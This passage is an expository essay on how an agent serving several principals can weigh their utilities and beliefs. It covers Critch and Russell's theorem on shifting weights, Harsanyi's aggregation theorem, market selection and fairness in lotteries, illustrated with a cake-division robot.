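Suppose the robot gives each principal a weight of 1/2. If we double Alice's utilities to 0, 40 and 60 and halve her weight to 1/4, every policy has the same weighted sum as before. The weights become 1/3 for Alice and 2/3 for Bob when we rescale them to add up to 1. The robot's "probability" that Alice counts has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, although neither her preferences nor the robot's treatment of her has changed. If we instead multiplied Bob's utilities by 999 and divided his weight by 999, we could say that the robot is 99.9% sure that only Alice counts, but it would still halve the cake.

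The robot's choices depend on the product of each weight and the scale of its utility function, so neither means anything until the other is fixed. The prior in the complete class theorem has the same problem if the scales can differ between worlds. Demski obtains the utilities by applying the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem separately in each world, which leaves each world's scale arbitrary. Doubling the scale in one world then halves that world's relative probability in the prior. The prior represents beliefs only if some further assumption, such as a prize with the same value in every world, gives the worlds a common scale.

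Evidence may also have no bearing on the coin. Suppose Alice and Bob agree about how the world works and differ only in what they want. Whatever the agent has done, its observations *o* then have the same probability P(*o*) for both of them. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed on 1 is

w¹ × P(*o*) / (w¹ × P(*o*) + w² × P(*o*)) = w¹

If Alice and Bob expect the same observations, the posterior equals the prior after every history, so the agent never learns which principal "really" counts. Critch and Russell derive the fixed weighted sum from this case. If their expectations differ, the weights change with the evidence, as the next section explains.

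### What the coin could stand for

Since the mathematics doesn't say what the probabilities are about, people have filled the gap in different ways.

John Harsanyi interpreted the weights as the chance of being each person. *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (Mongin, 2001) traces the idea to William Vickrey in 1945 and, independently, Harsanyi in 1953. An impartial observer compares societies without knowing which person they will be, and assumes an equal chance of being anyone. If the observer obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, they rank societies by the average of everyone's utilities. In the cake example, an observer with an even chance of being Alice or Bob values halving the cake at 20 and either of the other divisions at 15.

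Vickrey's observer is uncertain only about their income and judges each income by their own tastes. Harsanyi's observer, at least from 1955, also takes on the other person's tastes. This observer must therefore compare being Alice with half a cake to being Bob with a whole one. These comparisons, which social choice theorists call *extended preferences*, fix the relative units of the utility functions. This reading assumes that the probabilities are equal, so all the difficulty of comparing people lies in setting the scales of their utility functions.

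Harsanyi thought that equal weights needed no separate ethical argument. He derives the average directly from rational choice under an equal probability of being put in anyone's place, in a passage quoted in the forum post *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*. Mongin disagrees and separates two steps, one from impartiality to ignorance and one from ignorance to equal probabilities, neither of which is logically compelling. The second relies on Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which has many critics. John Rawls, for example, held that one shouldn't model the observer's ignorance with probabilities at all. Mongin finds that if observers do use probabilities but may choose their own, each arrives at a weighted sum that depends on the observer. The same happens if observers have different extended preferences, and Mongin argues that Harsanyi gives no good reason why they should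 all agree.

The coin could instead stand for uncertainty about morality. The principals are then moral theories, and each weight is the agent's credence that a theory is correct. A commenter on Demski's post imagines learning from a usually reliable source that cows have feelings, and proposes a model with two worlds, one in which eating cows is wrong and one in which it isn't. The agent receives evidence about which world it is in and updates as usual. Here the weights are actual beliefs that people hold before anyone builds a mixture. But to decide what to do, the agent also needs to know how much is at stake according to each theory, and comparing those stakes requires a common scale.

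Moral theories also fit awkwardly into a Bayesian mixture. Each utility function in the mixture applies only in its own world, but a theory on which eating meat is wrong may imply that it is wrong even in worlds where a rival theory is correct. Demski calls such values "nosy" and tentatively suggests that nosiness acts like a probability, because the more a theory's concern is spread over other worlds, the less is left for its own.

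In the last of these readings, the weights represent bargaining power, and there is no uncertainty. Alice and Bob both know that they both exist, and each has a stake in what the robot does. Che and colleagues relate their sequences of weights to generalised Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of the parties' gains from agreement, with each gain raised to a power that represents the party's strength. Even here, a party's weight differs from its strength. Its weight in the matching weighted sum is its strength divided by its gain, because a small increase in that gain raises the logarithm of the product in proportion to this ratio. If Alice and Bob are equally strong and get nothing without an agreement, they halve the cake, and both weights are proportional to 1/20. Doubling Alice's utilities changes her weight to 1/40 but doesn't change her strength or the division of the cake.

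These readings differ on what should change a weight. A moral argument can change a credence, and a better outside offer can improve Alice's bargaining position, but neither should affect an impartial observer's chance of being Alice. The Mixture Lemma holds under all three readings, so it doesn't determine which one is right.

### When every policy is Pareto-optimal

Weights are most naturally read as beliefs when a single agent doesn't know its environment. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) studies an agent that knows only that the true environment belongs to a finite or countably infinite class. The agent gives every environment in the class a positive weight and follows the policy with the highest weighted average of expected rewards. The reward is part of the agent's observations and lies between 0 and the same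 maximum in every environment. All the environments therefore share one scale, and Hutter can treat the weights as prior degrees of belief.

Hutter proved that this policy is Pareto-optimal over the class, with environments in place of principals. As before, a policy that dominated it would have a higher weighted average, because the weights are positive. The same reasoning limits what the agent could gain by switching policies. If another policy does worse in just one environment, which has a weight of 0.8, then it can do better in an environment with a weight of 0.2 by at most four times that loss.

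The class can be as large as all computable environments, roughly those that a computer program could simulate. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI uses this class and gives simpler environments more weight. AIXI is Pareto-optimal by Hutter's theorem, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that every other policy is too.

Leike and Hutter's proof is by contradiction. Suppose a policy π′ dominates π. Then there is some history after which the two policies first choose different actions and π′ does better in some environment. We can build a new environment that reproduces this history and then gives the agent the maximum reward forever if its next action is the one π would take, and nothing otherwise. The new environment is computable even if π is not, because it only has to store one finite history and one action. It is therefore in the class, and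 π does better in it than π′, which contradicts the assumption that π′ dominates π. They call these "buddy environments" because they keep a policy from being dominated by any other. The same theorem appears in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) for a somewhat smaller class, and both works note that the buddy environments need only finitely many states, so excluding complicated environments would not avoid the result.

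The same thing can happen with people. Throwing the cake away gives Alice and Bob (0, 0), which every other division dominates. If the robot also serves Carol, who wants nobody to have any cake, throwing it away becomes Pareto-optimal. With enough principals whose tastes vary enough, no policy is dominated, and the choice between policies depends entirely on the weights.

Leike and Hutter also show how strongly the prior can affect an agent's behavior. For any computable policy, they put about half of the prior on an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from that policy and then gives zero reward forever. The agent follows the policy as long as its expected future reward stays above a small threshold, which can be set as low as we like. Following the policy never reveals whether the agent is in this environment or the normal one, because both give the same probabilities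 to what the agent observes until it departs. The posterior odds between the two therefore stay equal to the prior odds, just as they do for Alice and Bob when they agree about how the world works. For an agent with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter prove that for every policy there is a prior that makes it the only optimal one while giving every computable environment a positive probability.

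## How the weights shift when the parties hold different beliefs

In the cake example so far, Alice and Bob agree about what each action will lead to. Critch and Russell then have them disagree about the colour of the cake, which nobody has seen yet. Alice assigns a 90% probability to red and 10% to green, and Bob assigns the reverse. Neither of them cares about the colour, but the robot will see it before acting, so the robot's policy can depend on it.

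Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and Bob, using his own probabilities, also expects 27. Both prefer this policy to halving the cake, which gives each 20. The policy is in effect a bet on the cake's colour. Critch and Russell compare it to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. His birth year may not affect anyone's plans, but once two people have bet on it, it determines who gets the money.

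### Why fixed weights fail after the robot has looked

Suppose instead that the robot looks at the cake and then maximises *r* times Alice's expected utility plus 1 − *r* times Bob's, where both expectations take the colour into account and *r* is the same for either colour. Critch and Russell prove that no value of *r* produces the bet.

Once the robot has seen the colour, it knows the result of every action, so it faces the original cake problem and, except in ties, does the same thing for either colour. Alice expects 0 if *r* is below the old threshold of 1/3, Bob expects 0 if *r* is above 2/3, and each expects 20 if *r* is in between.

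At the thresholds, the robot could break a tie one way for red cakes and another way for green ones, but this still doesn't let both Alice and Bob expect more than 20. At *r* = 1/3, the tie is between halving the cake and giving it all to Bob, so Alice never gets more than half and can't expect more than 20. At *r* = 2/3, the same limit applies to Bob. Whatever the value of *r*, at least one of them expects 20 or less, compared with 27 from the bet.

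This may seem to contradict the earlier result that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights. But those weights multiply the expected utilities that Alice and Bob calculate before anyone sees the cake. Let A(red) be Alice's utility from what the robot does with a red cake, and define A(green), B(red) and B(green) in the same way. With a weight of *w* on Alice, the sum is

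*w* × [0.9 × A(red) + 0.1 × A(green)] + (1 − *w*) × [0.1 × B(red) + 0.9 × B(green)]

The robot can choose separately for each colour, so we can collect the terms for a red cake:

0.9*w* × A(red) + 0.1(1 − *w*) × B(red)

With equal starting weights, Alice's utility counts nine times as much as Bob's if the cake is red, so the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 when rescaled to add up to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, halving it 20, and giving it to Bob 3. If the cake is green, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, and Bob gets the whole cake.

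Equal weights are not essential. After a red cake, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is 9*w*/(1 − *w*), and she gets everything if this is above 2, which means *w* is above 2/11. After a green cake, the ratio is *w*/(9(1 − *w*)), and Bob gets everything if this is below 1/2, which means *w* is below 9/11. The bet is therefore optimal for any starting weight on Alice from 2/11 to 9/11. More lopsided weights give other policies:

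| Alice's starting weight | If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/19 | Bob gets it | Bob gets it | 0 | 30 |
| 1/19 to 2/11 | Each gets half | Bob gets it | 18 | 29 |
| 2/11 to 9/11 | Alice gets it | Bob gets it | 27 | 27 |
| 9/11 to 18/19 | Alice gets it | Each gets half | 29 | 18 |
| Above 18/19 | Alice gets it | Alice gets it | 30 | 0 |

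Always halving the cake, which was Pareto-optimal when the colour didn't come into it, is no longer optimal for any weights.

### The general rule

Critch and Russell's main result, their Theorem 3, extends this calculation to any number of steps. Let *h* be a history made up of observations *o* and past actions *a*, and let α be a choice of probabilities for the next action. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some starting weights, it chooses the α after each history that maximises

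w¹ × P¹(*o* | do(*a*)) × E¹[U¹ | *h*; α] + w² × P²(*o* | do(*a*)) × E²[U² | *h*; α]

taking its own later choices as given. The expression P¹(*o* | do(*a*)) is the probability that Alice's prior gives to the observations if someone simply sets the actions to *a*. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It leaves out the probabilities with which the policy chose those actions, since these are the same whoever is right about the world.

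The agent therefore calculates each principal's expected utility using that principal's own beliefs, updated on the evidence. It also multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal assigned to everything the agent has observed.

The proof is short. By the Mixture Lemma, a Pareto-optimal policy is one that is optimal for the single decision problem with the hidden coin B. Such a policy chooses the action with the highest expected utility after each history, and that expected utility splits according to how the coin landed:

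E[U | *h*; α] = P(B = 1 | *h*) × E¹[U¹ | *h*; α] + P(B = 2 | *h*) × E²[U² | *h*; α]

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the coin landed on 1:

P(B = 1 | *h*) = w¹ × P¹(*o* | do(*a*)) / [w¹ × P¹(*o* | do(*a*)) + w² × P²(*o* | do(*a*))]

The formula for B = 2 has the same denominator. Since the denominator doesn't depend on the next action, we can drop it, which leaves the expression in the theorem.

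The statement needs two small corrections. The starting weights must be strictly positive, as in the Mixture Lemma, and the "only if" half must be limited to histories that the policy can reach. If the robot never opens a certain door, its plans for behind that door don't affect anyone's expected utility, so the policy can be Pareto-optimal however bad those plans are.

If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, P¹(*o* | do(*a*)) and P²(*o* | do(*a*)) are always equal, so they cancel and the weights stay fixed. The weights also stay fixed if Alice and Bob disagree only about things that the agent never observes.

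Such disagreements can still affect what the agent does. Suppose the cake is in one of two closed boxes. Alice is 90% sure it is in the left box, and Bob is 90% sure it is in the right one. If the robot hands Alice the left box and Bob the right one, each expects 27. The robot has observed nothing, so the weights are still equal, but it has used Alice's beliefs to value Alice's box and Bob's beliefs to value Bob's. A robot that averaged their beliefs would consider each box equally likely to contain the cake. It would value the same deal at 15 for each of them, so it would open the boxes and halve the cake instead.

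### Rewarding good predictions with influence

An agent should rely more on the beliefs of whoever predicts better, which is common sense, but it should also give more weight to what that person wants, which is less obvious. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work with Russell, Critch (2017) stresses that this follows from Pareto optimality and is not an extra assumption. If the agent's priorities didn't shift in this way, Alice and Bob could both gain, by their own beliefs, from adding a bet to the policy. A Pareto-optimal policy already includes every such bet that both would accept.

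Each party agrees because each expects its own weight to rise. With equal starting weights, Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that her weight will rise to 0.9 and a 10% chance that it will fall to 0.1, so she expects it to be 0.82 on average after the robot sees the cake. Bob expects the same for his own weight, although the two weights will add up to 1.

Critch also considers taking the hidden coin literally, so that evidence about cakes would be evidence about whose utility function is correct to pursue. Critch calls this reading unnatural, because the coin is a fiction that ties facts to values even when Alice and Bob keep the two apart, but suggests it might explain why many people feel they can find objective answers to moral questions by observing the world. Someone roughly following a Pareto-optimal compromise between several outlooks might experience a shift in the weights as a moral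 discovery.

### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent that follows the theorem. They used FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent moves one square at a time across a grid to reach a goal. They added a second goal and gave the agent two principals. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach Goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach Goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to an unintended neighbouring square. The agent always knows where it is. They found its policy by solving the Bayesian mixture with a standard approximate method that uses a sample of 331 possible belief states.

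The agent first ran in a world where every move succeeds. It set off towards Goal 2, but turned towards Goal 1 after making eight successful moves in a row by the ninth frame of the recorded run. Principal 1 had given those eight successes a probability of 1, and Principal 2 had given them 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the ratio of Principal 1's weight to Principal 2's had grown about sixfold.

In the slippery world, the agent's first move failed. Principal 1 had given this a probability of zero, so that principal's weight immediately fell to zero and the agent headed for Goal 2. No later evidence could have restored the weight, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Any principal who gives zero probability to something that then happens loses all influence in this way, but one who had allowed a 1% chance of a slip would have kept some.

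Desai and colleagues then estimated the reward the losing principal would expect at each point on the two routes. At each point, they ran 100 simulations of the agent in the world that principal believed in, and averaged the rewards. Principal 2's expectations stayed high until the agent turned away from Goal 2, then dropped sharply. Principal 1's collapsed after the first slip. The simulations show when a losing party would be most tempted to back out, though two runs on a small grid can only illustrate the theorem, which had already been proved.

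### Syndicates and markets

Critch and Russell surveyed research on agents with several objectives and found nothing on principals with different beliefs. But economists had studied much the same problem since the 1960s, in work on how groups share risky income.

*A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (Wilson, 1967) derives how a group of investors should pay itself dividends over time in one tractable case. In this case, the group acts like a single investor whose probabilities and attitude to risk combine those of its members according to explicit formulas. *The Theory of Syndicates* (Wilson, 1968) studies groups that must make a joint decision under uncertainty and share the payoff, and whose members may differ in their beliefs and risk tolerance.

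Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981), in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, give an example in which two people share a payoff that depends on a number *s* between 0 and 1. Each person's utility is the logarithm of their share. One thinks all values of *s* are equally likely, and the other thinks larger values are more likely, with density 2*s*. One Pareto-optimal contract gives the first person a fraction 1/(1 + 2*s*) of the payoff and the second person the rest. Their shares are therefore in the ratio 1 to 2*s*, the same as the ratio of the probability densities they assigned to the value of *s* that occurred.

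The cake would work the same way if the robot could cut it anywhere and Alice's and Bob's utilities were the logarithms of their shares. Each principal's share would then equal their current weight, so with equal starting weights, Alice would get 90% of a red cake and 10% of a green one. With other utility functions, the shares match the weights less closely, as when Alice gets all of a red cake although Bob still has a weight of 0.1.

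The closest match to Theorem 3 is in the economics of markets. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) studies an economy that goes on forever, in which traders with different beliefs share a single good. Every Pareto-optimal allocation maximises a weighted sum of the traders' expected utilities. It follows that, if the traders are equally patient, then after any given history the product of a trader's weight, the probability the trader gave to that history, and the trader's marginal utility from the good must be the same for every trader. The product of the first two is the shifting weight in Theorem 3.

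Nobody in such a market has to calculate these weights. When the traders have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, each spends the same fraction of their wealth and bets the rest on the possible events in proportion to the probabilities they assign. Those who gave a higher probability to what happened end up with a larger share of the total wealth. Blume and Easley call the market a "Bayesian learner" because these shares change exactly as a Bayesian's probabilities would.

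The idea of multiplying weights by probabilities therefore predates 2017. Theorem 3 extends it from the division of goods to any agent that acts repeatedly, including one whose actions affect what it observes and whose principals care about the whole sequence of states.

### Who keeps their weight in the long run

Suppose a new cake arrives every day, and colours are independent from one day to the next. Alice always gives red a probability of 0.9, and Bob always gives it 0.1. Each red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 9, and each green one divides it by 9. If 12 of the first 20 cakes are red, the ratio is 9¹² / 9⁸ = 9⁴ = 6,561 times its starting value. If the weights started equal, Alice now gets the whole cake every day, even if it is green.

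Neither forecast was good, because red came up 60% of the time. Alice's was only less bad. Economists usually measure the error with *relative entropy*, which for a true distribution ρ and a forecast ρ*ⁱ* is

I(ρ*ⁱ*) = the sum, over all outcomes *s*, of ρ(*s*) × log[ρ(*s*) / ρ*ⁱ*(*s*)]

It is zero for a perfect forecast and positive for any other. If the true probability of red is 0.6, it is about 0.31 for Alice and 0.75 for Bob, using natural logarithms. By the law of large numbers, the logarithm of the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's grows by an average of 0.75 − 0.31 = 0.44 per cake. The ratio therefore grows exponentially, and Bob's weight tends to zero.

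This is an example of *market selection*, in which markets take wealth away from people who predict badly. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, found that among traders who are equally patient and decide for themselves how much to save, those who predict accurately end up the most prosperous and drive the others out. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, only traders' beliefs and patience determine who survives in the long run, regardless of their attitudes to risk.

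Alice and Bob are equally accurate if exactly half of all cakes are red in the long run. The logarithm of the ratio of their weights is then a random walk that is equally likely to go up or down each day. Alice will at some point hold nearly all the weight, then Bob will, and they will keep alternating forever instead of settling near an even split.

Selection also loses information. When cakes are red 60% of the time, an even average of Alice's and Bob's forecasts would be 0.5, which is close to the truth, but the mixture's forecast approaches Alice's 0.9. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the same criticism of market selection, which removes any accuracy gained by balancing opposite biases.

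In practice, people would learn from the cakes. Suppose Alice knows 60% of cakes are red, while Bob starts out thinking every frequency from 0 to 1 is equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule. Bob's forecasts will converge to Alice's, but his weight will fall relative to hers in the meantime. With equal starting weights and 60% of the cakes red, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is about 8 to 1 after 100 cakes and 81 to 1 after 10,000. Bob's weight still tends to zero, though far more slowly than before. If Alice had also started with a smooth spread of probability over all the frequencies, the ratio would converge to a finite number and both would keep some weight. Blume and Easley found the same pattern in markets, where, other things being equal, Bayesians with the truth among their hypotheses do better than other traders, and those with fewer parameters to learn do better than those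 with more.

*Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) disproved one of their theorems about learning with a counterexample. The theorem gave a condition that was supposed to guarantee that a trader's wealth share goes to zero when traders both learn and differ in patience. The cake calculations don't rely on that condition.

*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares Bayesian investors with investors who use *no-regret* algorithms, which come from computer science and make no assumptions about how the world works. An investor's regret is how much more the logarithm of their wealth would have grown with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. No-regret algorithms keep this gap small relative to the length of time.

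An investor survives if and only if their regret stays within a constant of every competitor's. A no-regret investor can therefore lose everything to a Bayesian who started with finitely many hypotheses, one of them true, even if the gap in their regret grows only logarithmically with time. But if none of the Bayesian's hypotheses is true, the no-regret investor wins, however small the Bayesian's error. Tiny random mistakes in updating are also enough to ruin a Bayesian. Since wealth in this market changes by the same rule as the weights in Theorem 3, a principal who is slightly and permanently wrong can expect to lose all influence to one who keeps adapting.

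Easley and colleagues suggest modifying the updating so that the weight on any hypothesis never falls too low to recover. A robot could protect Bob in the same way, so that he would regain influence if the cakes started coming out green. But Theorem 3 rules out such a floor. A robot that used one would generally give up some bet that Alice and Bob both wanted at the start.

Market selection can also fail. Blume and Easley's result requires *complete markets*, in which people can bet on every event. They note that without complete markets, an overly optimistic trader may save too much and come to dominate the market. An agent is like a complete market only when its policy can depend on everything it has observed. Selection also takes time. In the model of *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), people have finite lives and new people keep arriving,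 so those with accurate beliefs die before they can profit from them. Something similar could happen in a foundation or a treaty organisation if new members joined with fresh weights.

### What the parties need to know about each other

Theorem 3 assumes that Alice and Bob still disagree even though they have common knowledge of the policy and of each other's priors, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people share a prior, update it by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of their current probabilities for an event, those probabilities must be equal. Different information alone therefore can't explain the disagreement about the cake. Alice and Bob must have started from different priors, or at least one of them must be failing to update correctly.

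Often, though, people disagree because they have seen different things. If Alice learns that Bob has visited the bakery, she should move towards his view before she agrees to bet. Critch suggests that she might also give up some of her starting weight in exchange for what Bob knows, but the theorem doesn't determine how much weight she should give up. They could each state how their beliefs would depend on the other's, then look for a pair of beliefs consistent with both statements. There may be several such pairs, and it is unclear which one to pick.

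The parties also have to report their beliefs honestly, and they may have reason not to. Suppose the robot uses equal starting weights and believes what Alice reports. If she says red and green are equally likely, a red cake puts her weight and Bob's in the ratio 0.5 to 0.1, and she still gets all of it. A green cake makes the ratio 0.5 to 0.9, which is just high enough for the robot to halve the cake. By her true beliefs, Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, instead of the 27 she would expect if she reported honestly, while Bob expects only 18. Critch lists such misreporting among the unsolved problems, along with the temptation to exaggerate how well one could do without an agreement.

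### When the loser wants to leave

Suppose the cake is red. Bob is about to get nothing and would rather go back to halving it. Alice has no reason to agree, since any change that helped Bob would now hurt her. The robot won't change course either, because it is carrying out the plan that was optimal from the start. Bob can change the outcome only by breaking the agreement, either by unplugging the robot or by seizing the cake. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their approach works only if the parties are willing to uphold the contract after its bets have been settled.

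If either party could insist on halving the cake after seeing its colour, the bet would be worthless and both would be back to 20. Intermediate cases are possible too. Suppose that a party who loses the bet can walk away and secure a utility of *d* for themselves, where *d* is at most 20, and that the robot has to match this to keep them in. It can do so by halving the cake some of the time. Each unit of utility for the loser costs the winner half a unit, so each party expects

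0.9 × (30 − *d*/2) + 0.1 × *d* = 27 − 0.35*d*

With *d* = 5, each party expects 25.25, which is still well above 20. A weaker commitment allows only a smaller bet, which lowers what both parties expect at the outset. Checking at the outset that the policy is better for everyone than no agreement is also not enough. With *d* = 5, the original bet passes that test easily, since 27 is more than 5, but whoever loses would still walk away.

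Critch was mainly concerned with two nations deciding whether to share a powerful AI system or race to build their own, a case in which commitment would be especially hard to secure. *New paper*, an announcement of the result by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Critch was a research fellow, notes that AI developers hold widely varying beliefs about how hard it is to align such systems with human values. A policy that gives more weight to the side whose predictions prove more accurate could make sharing more attractive to each side beforehand. The side whose predictions failed would then have to accept less and less influence over the system, though it might still be able to interfere with it or build another. Critch and Russell's model omits any such action by the principals after they have created the agent, which they leave to future work.

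## Harsanyi's theorem on group preferences

So far, Alice and Bob have only needed a policy for their robot. Suppose they also want a ranking of all lotteries on behalf of the two of them together. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that such a ranking has to take a particular form if three conditions hold:

- Every member ranks lotteries by expected utility.
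- The group also ranks lotteries by expected utility, using the same probabilities as the members.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. This is *Pareto indifference*.

The group's utility function W is then a weighted sum of the members' utility functions plus a constant:

W = w¹U¹ + w²U² + … + *c*

None of the conditions mentions adding anything up, so it is worth seeing where the sum comes from.

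### The proof

Suppose the robot can also throw the cake away, which gives Alice and Bob 0 each. A fair coin toss for the whole cake gives each an expected utility of 15. So does a lottery with a 3/4 chance of halving the cake and a 1/4 chance of throwing it away. Alice and Bob are both indifferent between these lotteries, so the group must be too. Since the group also ranks lotteries by expected utility,

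¾ × W(halve it) + ¼ × W(throw it away) = ½ × W(Alice gets it) + ½ × W(Bob gets it)

We can set W to 0 for throwing the cake away, and write its value as 30*a* when Alice gets the whole cake and 30*b* when Bob does. The equation then gives W(halve it) = 20*a* + 20*b*. The group could choose *a* and *b* freely, but they determine the value of halving the cake, and W equals *a* times Alice's utility plus *b* times Bob's.

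The general proof has three steps. First, Pareto indifference makes W the same for any two lotteries that give each member the same expected utility, so W depends only on the members' expected utilities. Second, when a coin of any bias decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is the average of its values for the two lotteries, weighted by the coin's probabilities, and so is the group's. Third, a function that preserves weighted averages in this way has a flat graph. With two members, the graph is a plane above the achievable set. The weights are its slopes in the two directions, and *c* is its height at (0, 0).

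Pareto indifference would have no effect if the robot had only its three original options, because no two lotteries over them give both Alice and Bob the same expected utilities. Any group utility function for the three options is a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities plus a constant, though the weights may be negative.

### The signs of the weights

Even with all four options, a group could set W equal to Alice's utility minus Bob's. It would be indifferent whenever they both were, but it would rather throw the cake away than give it to Bob. d'Aspremont and Mongin list this possibility of negative weights among the problems with treating the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, and solve it by strengthening the Pareto condition:

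| What the group must respect | Weights |
|---|---|
| Unanimous indifference | Any sign |
| Also, if every member likes L at least as much as M, so does the group | Can all be non-negative |
| Also, if in such a case at least one member strictly prefers L, so does the group | Can all be positive |

To see why, we can compare giving Alice the whole cake with throwing it away. Bob is indifferent and Alice gains 30, so the group's utility changes by 30w¹. The condition in the second row rules out a negative w¹, and the condition in the third row also rules out zero.

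This argument requires a pair of lotteries between which only Alice has a preference. *Independent Prospects* is the assumption that every member has such a pair. Under this assumption, the members' and group's utility functions determine the weights uniquely. The assumption fails if Alice and Bob have the same utility function U, and a group with W = U could then have weights of 1 and 0, a half and a half, or 2 and −1. The table therefore describes what the weights can be.

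Many people would start instead by requiring the group to prefer L to M whenever every member strictly does. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which is about how an AI should combine people's preferences, proves that this implies Pareto indifference as long as there is at least one pair of options that everyone ranks the same way. Suppose the group strictly preferred the coin toss for the whole cake to the 3/4 chance of halving it. We could raise that chance just enough that Alice and Bob both preferred it to the toss. If the increase were small enough, the group would still prefer the toss, against the preferences of both members. The post concedes that an AI could harmlessly have preferences of its own that only break ties, but even a tiny difference in W does more than break ties.

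### One set of weights for every comparison

The theorem about Pareto-optimal policies gives weights that fit a single policy, but other weights may fit it too. If a robot halves the cake, for example, the weight on Alice could be anything between 1/3 and 2/3. We can learn much more about the weights from a group preference. Suppose an 80% chance of Alice getting the whole cake, with nobody getting any otherwise, is exactly as good for the group as Bob getting the whole cake for certain. Then 24w¹ = 30w², so the weights are 5/9 for Alice and 4/9 for Bob. The group must then use these weights for every other comparison.

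Many reasonable ways of choosing a policy don't come from a ranking of this kind. Suppose a group ranks lotteries by the product of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. With the original options, the group halves the cake, which is Pareto-optimal. But the product is 0 if either person gets the whole cake, and 15 × 15 = 225 for a coin toss between those two outcomes. This violates the independence axiom, under which a coin toss between two equally good options is as good as either.

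Harsanyi's weights apply to only one profile of members' utility functions, and rescaling those functions can make any positive weights equal. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) therefore proves a version for rules that give a group ranking for every profile of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions. If the group's ranking of two lotteries depends only on the members' utilities from those two, the same weights apply to every profile. If the ranking also doesn't depend on which member has which utility function, the weights are equal.

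Someone still has to choose the units of the utility functions first. Mongin also proves that if rescaling one member's utility function could never change the group's ranking, the only possible rules would be dictatorships, a result closely related to Arrow's theorem.

### A coin toss for a kidney

Harsanyi's theorems require the members of the group to share the same probabilities. According to Mongin and Pivato (2016), the theorems hold for risk but do not extend to uncertainty in general, where people may disagree about how likely things are.

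*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) drops two of Harsanyi's axioms, completeness and continuity. The group and its members may therefore be unable to compare some options, and may care infinitely more about one good than another. The population may also be infinite. The paper represents these preferences with vectors instead of single utility numbers, and some vectors may be impossible to rank against each other. Given Pareto indifference and independence, the group's utility is still a linear function of the members' utilities.

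Independence is harder to give up. Diamond (1967) attacked it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. Suppose a hospital has one kidney, and Alice and Bob need it equally. In *Randomization and Fairness*, Segal sets out this case with a utility of 1 for getting the kidney and 0 for not getting it. If the group adds up the utilities, giving the kidney to either patient scores 1. A fair coin toss gives each patient an expected utility of ½, which also adds up to 1, so the group has no reason to toss the coin. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both patients a fair chance.

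Changing the weights doesn't help, because the score of a coin toss is the average of the scores of its outcomes and can't be higher than both. Weakening the Pareto condition doesn't help either, because the condition applies only to unanimous preferences, and Alice would rather have the kidney for certain than toss for it.

The philosopher John Broome and others reply that if the toss is fairer, that belongs in the description of the outcome. Losing a fair toss is a different outcome for Bob from being passed over without a chance. If being passed over lowers Bob's utility by a further 0.2, the utilities sum to 0.8 when Alice is given the kidney outright and to 1 with the toss. The sum then includes the harm of unfair treatment, and the group can prefer the toss without violating any axiom.

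Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, agree that outcomes need careful descriptions, but argue that this leaves open what the descriptions should be and whether they can avoid contradictions. Harsanyi's group must rank every lottery over outcomes, including one in which Alice is certain to win the kidney in a fair toss. This lottery is impossible, since a toss that Alice is certain to win isn't fair. New descriptions could also excuse any violation of independence, so the reply needs some limit on which differences count. The reply also makes the group's preferences depend on the past, because once Bob has lost a fair toss, the group doesn't want another.

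Bradley and Stefánsson prefer to treat the chance of a kidney as a good in its own right, whose value diminishes as the chance increases. If a half chance is worth 0.6 to each patient, the toss has a total value of 1.2. They cite evidence that people prefer known probabilities to unknown ones, which diminishing value would explain. Their approach gives up expected utility for the patients as well as the group. It also doesn't always favour a fair coin, because a biased one may give a higher total if the value of chances diminishes at different rates for Alice and Bob.

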